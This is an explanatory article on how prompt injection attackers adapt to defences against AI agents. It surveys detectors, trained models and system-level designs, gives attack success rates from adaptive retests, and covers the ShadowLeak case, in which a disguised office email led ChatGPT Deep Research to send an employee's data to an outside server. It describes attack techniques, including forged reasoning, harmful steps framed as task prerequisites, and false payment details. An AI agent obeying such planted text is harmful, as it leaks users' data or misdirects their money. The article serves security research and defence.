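# How prompt injection attackers adapt to defences and to the habits of users

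## Prompt injection and what it means for an attacker to adapt

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them even though its user didn't ask it to. The usual target today is an agent, an AI model that uses tools such as a browser, an email account or a terminal to carry out a task for a user. The software developer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), after Riley Goodside had demonstrated it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to do something else, which the model followed. Attempts at a defence began at about the same time, when Goodside tried longer prompts that warned the model about such tricks.

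### Why an agent can take an email for an order

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent opens the inbox, and the text of every message goes into the model's input along with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. One message looks like a supplier's enquiry, but it also contains instructions for the agent to forward certain other messages to an outside address. If the model follows those instructions, the agent sends the user's mail to a stranger as well as writing the summary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same example to explain the risk its own browser agent faces. In its version the instructions are in white text, so a user who opened the message would not see them.

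The attack involves three parties: the user, who owns the mailbox and sets the task; the agent, which has the user's access; and an outsider, who has no access but can put text where the agent will come across it. Security specialists call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, because someone without its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) instead compares the attack to phishing and classes it as social engineering, which means getting someone to act through deception or pressure rather than through a technical fault.

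Developers largely solved a similar problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. The fix is a parameterised query, which stops the database from treating what the visitor types as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix exists for language models. A model has no separate channels for data and instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and the supplier's email is as much a part of that text as the user's request. David C thought it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

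Developers use markers to separate the text a current model receives into the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. The model is supposed to treat tool output as information without authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far these labels govern what happens inside a model. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different labels so the probes could learn only the label. They then ran the probes on a short conversation in which every word carried the user's label. Style had more effect than the label, as the probes gave passages written like the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text.

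That case study was one conversation about gardening on one open model, though Ye and colleagues found similar results on others. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have other causes, but a further experiment strengthens the case that the confusion helps attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues reworded attacks that insert forged reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the model's habitual turns of phrase. Success fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that the style of a planted instruction can matter as much to an attacker as its content.

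### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

An injection is direct if the planted text arrives in the user's own message, and indirect if the agent reads it in a web page, email, file or tool result. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most work assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They found, for example, that even text that visitors to a web page could not see could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser. NIST, the US standards institute, calls indirect injection "agent hijacking".

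Greshake and colleagues also listed ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can put it on a public page and push that page up the search results, or email it to an assistant that reads the inbox. The attacker can also get the user to deliver it, by slipping instructions into a snippet that the user copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot. Pasted text reaches the model in the user's message, which makes the injection direct, even though an outsider wrote it and the user is the victim.

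Jailbreaking is a different attack, but people often confuse it with prompt injection, which led Willison (2024) to write a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". Willison says that prompt injection requires a trusted prompt joined to untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak targets the model's own safety filters, a distinction reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the attacks by whose intentions they defeat. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, usually to extract harmful content, while in a prompt injection somebody else works against the user, who may lose private data or have the agent send email in their name.

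The techniques for the two attacks still overlap. Ye and colleagues used forged reasoning for both, and Nasr and colleagues tested defences against both. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two attacks it measures.

### The main kinds of defence

The easiest defence is to add text to the prompt that stresses the user's task. For instance, a developer can repeat the request after the untrusted material or mark where that material begins and ends.

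In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Anthropic does this by planting injections in simulated web content and rewarding the model when it identifies them and refuses to comply.

A detector is a separate model or classifier that tries to flag injected instructions before the agent acts on them. Detectors are popular partly because they don't require changes to the main model and a company can update them quickly when a new attack appears.

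Some checks rely on a secret. In one design, a model has to repeat a secret word while the suspect text is in its input. If it fails to, the system flags the text as having diverted the model from its task.

All of these defences are meant to make an injection less likely to deceive the model. A system-level defence is designed on the assumption that one will, so it limits what the agent can do or where data can go even if the model is deceived. David C recommends putting most of the design effort into system-level defences, and passes on the rule that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that reads mail from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

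In October 2025 Meta proposed a related rule, the Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) discusses in *Prompt injection*. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the second property was meant to cover any system that matters, and Meta relabelled the two-property combinations on its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

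An agent that summarises email, looks things up in old messages and sends replies has all three properties. Meta's rule allows such an agent only under supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions. Much of the protection then depends on how carefully that person checks them.

### Static tests, adaptive attacks and the enemy who knows the system

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defence being tested. An attack is adaptive when the attacker revises it to suit a particular defence, using knowledge of the defence's design or responses. The same model can seem much more robust against one kind of attack than the other. NIST describes how its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the hijacking attacks from earlier tests much better than its predecessor had.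 CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise, meaning an attack on a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses, and developed new attacks for this model, which succeeded far more often.

The principle behind adaptive testing is much older than computers. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant the secrecy of the system's material parts (its tables, codebooks and devices), not of the key, which correspondents could change at will. If too many people held these parts, any engagement one of those people joined could expose the whole system.

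The argument fits commercial AI agents rather well. Anyone can open an account and probe the product for as long as they like, and staff and contractors know how the filters work. If a check relies on a hidden word, its designers can keep the word secret, like a cipher's key, but they should assume that attackers know the check exists and how it works. This is a severe standard, and a defence that fails it may still stop careless or opportunistic attackers, as Nasr and colleagues grant for detectors.

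Research on image classifiers shows that a defence can look strong when its inventors test it only against attackers who don't adapt to it. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it wrongly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published methods for detecting such images and considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knows its type but not its exact parameters, and one who knows everything. On pictures of handwritten digits, two of the detectors caught 98% or more of the unaware attacker's attacks. Carlini and Wagner then wrote attacks to fool the classifier and detector together. These succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness against attacks designed for them, three added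 a little, and two helped only on simple sets of images.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a technique for attacking another group of defences. An attacker usually finds an adversarial example by calculating, from the classifier's mathematics, which small change to the image raises the error most. Some defences contain a step that blocks this calculation. The attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation during the calculation, then use the resulting image against the real defence.

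*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of writing. Yet Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences and got past every one with well-known tools. Often the inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The word "adaptive" in a paper therefore guarantees little, and a reader has to ask what the attacker changed and in response to what. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the original tests were inadequate, but left open whether some of the underlying ideas might help.

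In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences for language models in the same way and noted a large difference from image classifiers. Algorithms that need little computation break image classifiers far better than people can, but automated search for text attacks was then slow and computationally intensive, and skilled people often did better.

Real attackers also differ in what they can observe. Someone who plants text in an email may never see what the agent did with it, which makes the attack difficult to revise. But they can test it on their own copy of the product. If that isn't possible, they can test it on another model and rely on transfer, which is when an attack developed against one model also works on another. Carlini and Wagner's partly informed attacker takes this approach. It trains a substitute model, finds an attack that works on it, and tries that attack on the original.

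### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. A scenario is one set-up, such as an email agent with a certain task and an attacker who wants a certain file. The choice between attempts and scenarios can change the figure greatly. If a tester makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and records ten successes in all, the rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario is 10% if all the successes fell in one scenario, and 100% if every scenario had one success.

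Anthropic's published rates for Claude in the browser, for instance, are percentages of individual attacks. The attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment, but the rates do not show the share of environments in which at least one attack worked.

A third measure is success within *k* attempts: the chance that at least one of *k* tries works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, it fails with probability 1 - *p*, and all *k* fail with probability (1 - *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

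1 - (1 - *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100 this is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker's chance of success passes 50% at the 69th try. If a better defence cuts *p* to 0.1%, the chance within 100 tries drops to about 10%, but 1,000 tries bring it back to 63%. When attempts take almost no effort or money, a low success rate per attempt gives less protection than it seems to.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can give a figure that is too high or too low. It is too high when some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If an attack always fails in 99 scenarios out of 100 and always succeeds in the other, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, and after 100 attempts in each scenario the attacker has still succeeded in only 1% of them. Tests by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, suggest that this happens in practice. According to Weights & Biases'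 *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repeated attempts raised the average success rate in those tests from 57% to 80%. If attempts had been independent, with a 57% success rate in every scenario, two tries would have been enough to reach 82%.

The formula gives too low a figure for an adaptive attacker, who studies each failure and rewrites the injection to raise *p* on the next try. But the attacker may not get 100 tries. David C points out that attackers will probably have to hone their attacks, and that a company that logs failed tool calls could catch them while they are still practising.

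### What an attacker can use about users

An attacker can fit an injection to users' habits as well as to a defence. Users' requests determine which material the agent reads and which planted instructions could pass for part of the job. The attacker can also imitate how users write. What users see and check determines how much the agent can do before anyone notices. Anything users paste or upload themselves reaches the agent with their authority.

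## Published defences retested by attackers who knew how they worked

The inventors of a new defence are usually the first to test it, and in research on prompt injection most of these tests have been static. One of the earliest adaptive retests was *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), in which Qiusi Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defences. They used four variants of a technique that uses a model's weights to calculate how to change the text of an injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks achieved high success rates fairly consistently. But most of the eight defences were simple prompts and detectors, and an outsider can't use the technique on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

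### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues released a much broader retest in October 2025 and published it the next year at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. The fourteen authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete to sell agents. The team tested whether a determined attacker could break each of twelve recent defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, regardless of how much computing it took. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

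The retests covered attackers with three levels of access. The first had the model's weights, the second saw the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs, and the third saw only the finished output. Every attack followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposed some text, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and revised them.

Zhan and colleagues used gradient attacks. Nasr and colleagues tried one against a single jailbreak defence but don't generally recommend the approach, because small changes of wording can alter a model's behaviour in ways the gradient calculation fails to predict.

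In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacking language model sends a candidate injection to the defended system, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. Training then adjusts the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring injections more likely. The attacking model also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. OpenAI has trained an attacker in a broadly similar way against ChatGPT's browser agent.

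The search attack keeps a pool of past injections and asks Gemini 2.5 Pro, without updating its weights, to rewrite a few of them based on their results. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10. Without a way to tell near misses from hopeless attempts, which a record of success or failure can't provide, the search would be little better than guessing. The attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

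The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, then revise their text, but they did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They therefore adapted to what they saw the system do, whereas the automated attackers could also exploit details of its design.

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent doing work such as handling email, Slack messages and travel bookings comes across a planted instruction. AgentDojo has its own fixed attack, a template that presents the attacker's goal as an important message. The results below are from Nasr and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro running the agent. Both attack columns give the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

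| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

### Prompts that stress the user's task

Spotlighting marks off the untrusted text in the prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Nasr and colleagues report that the fixed attack succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while their search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

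That contrast is real, but the 1% somewhat overstates the protection Spotlighting gave, because it was measured on a model that developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. The 95% doesn't hold for every model. On GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 75% with no defence. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so testing only that attack on that model would have made any defence look perfect.

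Contest participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. Attackers often got past both defences by presenting the harmful step as a prerequisite of the user's task. Reminding the agent of the task doesn't stop this, because the agent takes the harmful step to finish the task. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them.

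### Models trained on attacks

MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to ignore planted instructions. They reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The test of StruQ, an earlier defence of the same type, was simpler. The attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase instead of its answer. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case, mostly by imitating system-level instructions, the kind a developer would write. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model identifies the speaker partly from style.

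The training did make attacks harder. The fixed template succeeded in 35% of scenarios against ordinary Llama and 5% against MetaSecAlign. Successful searches typically took 14 queries against Llama and 37 against MetaSecAlign, a difference that would matter little to an attacker who had a few dozen tries rather than a handful.

Nasr and colleagues explain the failure by comparison with image classifiers. Training a classifier on a fixed set of attacks taught it to resist those attacks and few others. Classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when researchers generated new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training. The two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, did no better than the others, with attack success rates of 96% to 100%.

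### Detectors

Three of the four detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small classifiers trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. During the search, the attacker could see whether the detector had flagged each attempt, along with its confidence score. On Gemini, the search succeeded in 71% of scenarios against PIGuard and in at least 90% against each of the other detectors.

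Many of the injections that got through looked like routine business notes, with no instruction to disregard the user and nothing obviously harmful. Whether such a note is malicious depends on what the user asked for and whether the company really has the procedure described, and a detector can't determine either from the text alone. A detector that flagged every note of this sort would also block a lot of genuine correspondence.

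PIGuard did better and stopped the fixed attack completely, but with it running the agent finished only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A detector can always catch more attacks by flagging more text. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether any of the robustness would remain if the developers tuned the detectors to a false alarm rate that customers would accept.

### Checks that rely on a secret

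Data Sentinel checks for injections by asking a model to repeat a secret word while the suspect text is in its input. The Data Sentinel paper reported that the check missed almost no injections, including some from adaptive attacks. In the retest, the user asked a model either to judge the sentiment of a text or to decide whether it was spam, and the attacker had to get past the check and make the model do the other task. The attack got past the check, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

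The attack worked by redefining the task in terms that still sounded like the original one. Without ever learning the secret word, the attacker found a way to divert the model while leaving it able to repeat the word. The early attempts failed, then a few partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined those into a precise attack on the mechanism.

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request can't have been the cause, and MELON flags an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about this design, because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the normal run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker the MELON paper and code. It soon found that it could make the injected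 instruction conditional on the agent's task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

This result isolates the value of knowing how a defence works better than any other in the study, and it shows a gain of 19 percentage points. The contest participants, who lacked that knowledge, found MELON hard to beat. In one scenario, 11.1% of their submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode with no defence, compared with 0.4% with MELON in place. They still produced 69 successful attacks on MELON.

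### People against automated search

The contest and the automated search overlapped in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and in every one at least one contestant succeeded.

The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred worked on each scenario while the search was run only once. Comparing the search with individual contestants is fairer, though only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer. Nasr and colleagues think the search would have done considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

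The contest's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without a detector. The detector probably didn't make the agent easier to attack. The scoring rules may explain part of the gap, because shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants who had found a working attack could gain points by submitting trimmed versions of it.

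### What a real attacker would lack

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defences. They often followed the test procedure of each defence's inventors, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ between defences. They also had to check the successful attacks by hand. In one test, the reinforcement learning attacker learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited a tendency of language models and revealed nothing about the defence.

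The search was allowed 800 queries per scenario but seldom needed them all. On Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. A real attacker could probably send that many, but would seldom see the victim's tool calls, let alone a detector's confidence score.

Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker in AutoDojo. It knows the general types of defence but not which one it faces. It learns only how many times an injection succeeded, as a fraudster would by counting the payments that arrive. It also has to use the same injection for several different user requests, because a real attacker can't know what each user will ask. A language model studies the record, guesses why attempts failed and writes a new version, repeating this process just six times.

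Ma and colleagues ran the attack on 389 combinations of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28%. GPT-4o-mini is an older and fairly vulnerable OpenAI model, and success was much lower on some other models, at 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude resisted nearly every attack even without a defence, so its low figures are weak evidence of PIGuard's effectiveness.

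The injections that passed PIGuard often contained no sentence that read as a command. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had written false payment details into the bill as ordinary entries. The agent made a payment, as the user had asked, but sent the money to the wrong account.

How precisely a user words a request therefore affects how well a detector can protect them. Ma and colleagues divided the user tasks by how much they left to outside content. When a request spelled out the action and all its details, the attack on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded in 17% of cases. When the request left the action itself to outside content, for example by telling the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, the attack succeeded in 54%. The 54% figure comes from only 24 cases, built from four user tasks. A second set of simulated tasks showed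 the same pattern for software development and shopping but not for everyday errands. Still, people use agents largely to avoid spelling out every detail, and an attacker may be able to supply the details they leave out.

### Pop-ups that agents read from the screen

Some agents work from screenshots of web pages, so an attacker can use a page's appearance as well as its text. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built pages with pop-ups like those people click through every day, which asked visitors to prove they were human, sign in again or allow notifications. The harmful destination was in the page's code and didn't show on the screen. An attack counted as a success if the agent requested a file, typed into a fake login form or granted a permission.

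The adaptive attacker had a description of each defence and up to ten evaluations per page to improve the pop-up. Averaged over the defences, it succeeded in about 92% of runs, both for agents that see only the screen and for agents that also get a list of the page's elements. The original pop-ups had already succeeded in 92% and 89% of runs, respectively, with no defence, and most of the defences had almost no effect on them, so the average is limited evidence of adaptation.

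SnapGuard, a detector that examines the screenshot, was the clearest exception. With SnapGuard protecting agents that had the list of page elements, the original attack succeeded 15.9% of the time and the adapted attack 80.6%. The lower figure was partly luck, because nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger. Adaptation also weakened a defence that shows the agent worked examples of caution, raising the attack's success rate on screen-only agents from 36.9% to 69.8%.

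Zhang and colleagues also tried to strengthen a detector by training it on their attack pages. It then stopped all of the original, fixed attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for screen-only agents and 77% for the others. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. An agent with such a detector would keep stopping at genuine login requests, and its owner might well turn the detector off.

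### Limits on what the agent can do

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences but left out system-level defences that fix the agent's plan in advance, because the design of those defences would have made their attacks fail in most scenarios. If the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside text, that text cannot add new actions.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes this approach furthest. One model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and web pages and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but can't call tools. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from, and checks that record against a policy before every tool call.

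Progent restricts which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and may update them during the task, and ordinary software enforces them. DRIFT also plans the permitted steps in advance, but it relies on a language model during the task to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's request. ROPE traces the sensitive arguments of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks the call if they came from untrusted content.

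Ma and colleagues included all four in their test. These are their results on GPT-4o-mini, with three detectors for comparison (DataFilter is a language model trained to delete injected instructions):

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | AutoDojo's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
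| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes scores below the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text, whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked better. Even counting the better attack in each case, attacks succeeded far less often against the four system-level defences than against the detectors. Adaptation raised the success rate on this model only against DRIFT, the one defence of the four whose language model judges the content of instructions during the task. These defences also did better when users left the action open, although on another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the attack succeeded against Progent in 21% of those cases.

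The comparison calls for caution for three reasons. Some of the AutoDojo researchers helped to invent ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard. To save money, the team also developed its attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a different helper model from the one in the final test, so an attacker who practised on the real configuration might do better. Finally, AutoDojo allowed only six revisions, far fewer than the hundreds of queries available to Nasr and colleagues.

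The other retest, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, concentrated on Progent and attacked its one obvious weak point, the language model that updates the rules. The injection presented the harmful action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorised, in the hope that this model would permit it. The test was run three times on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The fixed attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases against Progent.

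The adaptive attack thus did worse than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording meant for the rule-writing model probably also made the injection less persuasive to the agent, which had to act on it. An injection often has to get past a defence as well as persuade the agent, and knowing more about one can distract an attacker from the other. Ma and colleagues met a similar problem when they gave AutoDojo's attacker extra information about PIGuard, including the detector's scores. Success fell from 28.0% to 23.4% because the attacker concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote injections that the agent then ignored.

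Narisetty and colleagues tried one attack template on one weak model, and concede that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. One of the three groups of tasks had no successful attacks even without Progent, which lowers all the averages. In the other two, the attack success rates were about 39% without Progent, 6% with it and 4% under the adaptive attack. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. Progent's inventors had earlier reported rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks on a stronger model.

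### What an attacker can still reach

System-level defences give much less protection when the attacker's goal fits within the user's task. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that need an additional tool from attacks that only change the input to a permitted one. If a user asks an agent to summarise a document and publish the summary, the agent needs permission to publish. An attacker who wants to change what it publishes needs no further permission, so restricting the agent's tools doesn't help.

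Checking the origin of each argument, as CaMeL and ROPE do, closes part of this gap, but causes trouble when the user wants outside text to determine an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it contains a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. In such cases, CaMeL asks the user for approval. But the attacker can also deceive the user, who may stop reading the approval requests if there are too many.

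Some attacks involve no forbidden action. A planted document can lead an agent to write a misleading summary, and the user may then act on it. The CaMeL paper says explicitly that the system doesn't try to prevent this. The paper also demonstrates two ways private information could leak out of CaMeL indirectly, one of which uses errors the attacker deliberately triggers. Most of these designs also trust whatever the user types or pastes.

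### The cost in usefulness

These defences can make an agent much less useful, though published estimates of the loss vary widely. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's inventors reported that an agent under attack solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The agent ran on o3, a strong reasoning model from OpenAI. In the AutoDojo tests on GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.7% to 26.3%. The results may differ partly because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing any of the data. A study by He and colleagues put the loss at about 20% and found that CaMeL used around five times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

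Progent seems to do little harm to GPT-4o-mini's performance on AgentDojo, where it lowered the share of tasks completed by less than four percentage points. But Narisetty and colleagues, using their smaller model, found that it cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about fifteen times as many calls to a language model. When Ma and colleagues moved to a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the share that GPT-4o-mini finished from 46.7% to 6.7%. An agent that fails at nearly everything is hard to hijack, so a low attack success rate on such tasks is no great achievement. With ROPE, the model finished 43.3% of tasks on the same benchmark, and the attack success rate was 2.9%.

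AttriGuard, designed by He and colleagues, is meant to give similar protection without a fixed plan. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent on a version of the outside content stripped of most of its power to command, and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. He and colleagues tested it with an adapted version of the attack framework of Nasr and colleagues, giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence and a large budget. The attack succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for other defences that had done well in static tests. With AttriGuard, the agent completed about 3% fewer tasks and used twice as many tokens. These figures come from the inventors, who acknowledge that the design offers no guarantee. They also exclude cases in which the user hands a decision over entirely to outside content, such as the to-do list that proved vulnerable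 in AutoDojo.

### Attacks that never get started

A low success rate under adaptive attack may only mean that the attack failed to find a starting point. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, encountered this problem with a new form of adversarial training, which trains a model to respond to a task containing an injection as the original model would respond to the same task without it. In static tests on AgentDojo, the training cut the attack success rate against Google's Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before.

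They then tried PISmith, an adaptive attack that uses reinforcement learning to improve by comparing attempts that earned different rewards. For most combinations of model and defence, every attempt earned zero, so PISmith had no differences to learn from. The defences may have been strong, or PISmith's first attempts may just have been too poor to get any response. A human attacker, or a search that rewards near misses, might have found a way in. PISmith's results also depend heavily on how long it trains. When Ma and colleagues gave it its full published training schedule instead of a small amount of training, it did substantially better against other defences.

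Dhouib and colleagues claim protection only against static attacks. They did not present the zeros as a result, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

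## A malicious email written like ordinary office correspondence

Most of these attacks ran in simulated inboxes, but in June 2025 researchers at the security company Radware made one work on ChatGPT itself. Their email got ChatGPT to send an employee's name and address to a server standing in for an attacker's. Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (2025) made the attack public that September. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) used the same email as its main example of how prompt injection was changing.

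The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts, and it can also browse the web.

### The email and how the researchers developed it

The email looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, with a friendly greeting and a short to-do list. The list mixed routine items with a request to find an employee's details in the inbox and submit them to what appeared to be a compliance system. In the email, the researchers told the assistant that it had full authorisation to do this and that the report would be deficient if it didn't. An attacker could also hide the instructions from the user by writing them in tiny or white text.

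In Radware's example, the user asked for deep research into that day's emails and told the agent to check every source that might be relevant to the process for a new employee. Besides the malicious email, the inbox held a genuine HR message containing the employee's details. The agent read both and sent the details to the attacker without asking the user. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not inspect it on its own network.

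OpenAI reports that the email worked 50% of the time with this request. In Radware's tests, a version with a simple instruction and a plain web address worked about half the time. Adding urgency and a more official-looking address improved the rate considerably, and the final version worked every time in repeated tests. Neither company gives the number of attempts. Both tested a case that favoured the attacker, in which the victim had a suitable HR message in the inbox and made a suitable request on the day the email arrived. The figures therefore don't measure the risk to an ordinary user.

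Radware's longer report, also titled *ShadowLeak*, describes the researchers' early failed attempts. The agent refused a plain instruction to send the data to an outside address. It also refused when the researchers claimed the user had requested the transfer, because it noticed the inconsistency. The researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and read the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, which helped them see where each attempt had failed.

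They found it fairly easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but much harder to get the agent to carry out a suspicious action. Several of their later changes addressed limits on what the agent would open or send. The office prose was therefore only part of the attack, and much of the rest came from patient study of the product.

Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025 and supplied a more reliable variant the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then marked it resolved on 3 September. On 26 September Radware reported a way round OpenAI's strengthened restrictions, and OpenAI fixed this on 16 December. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the method.

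### From blunt commands to plausible requests

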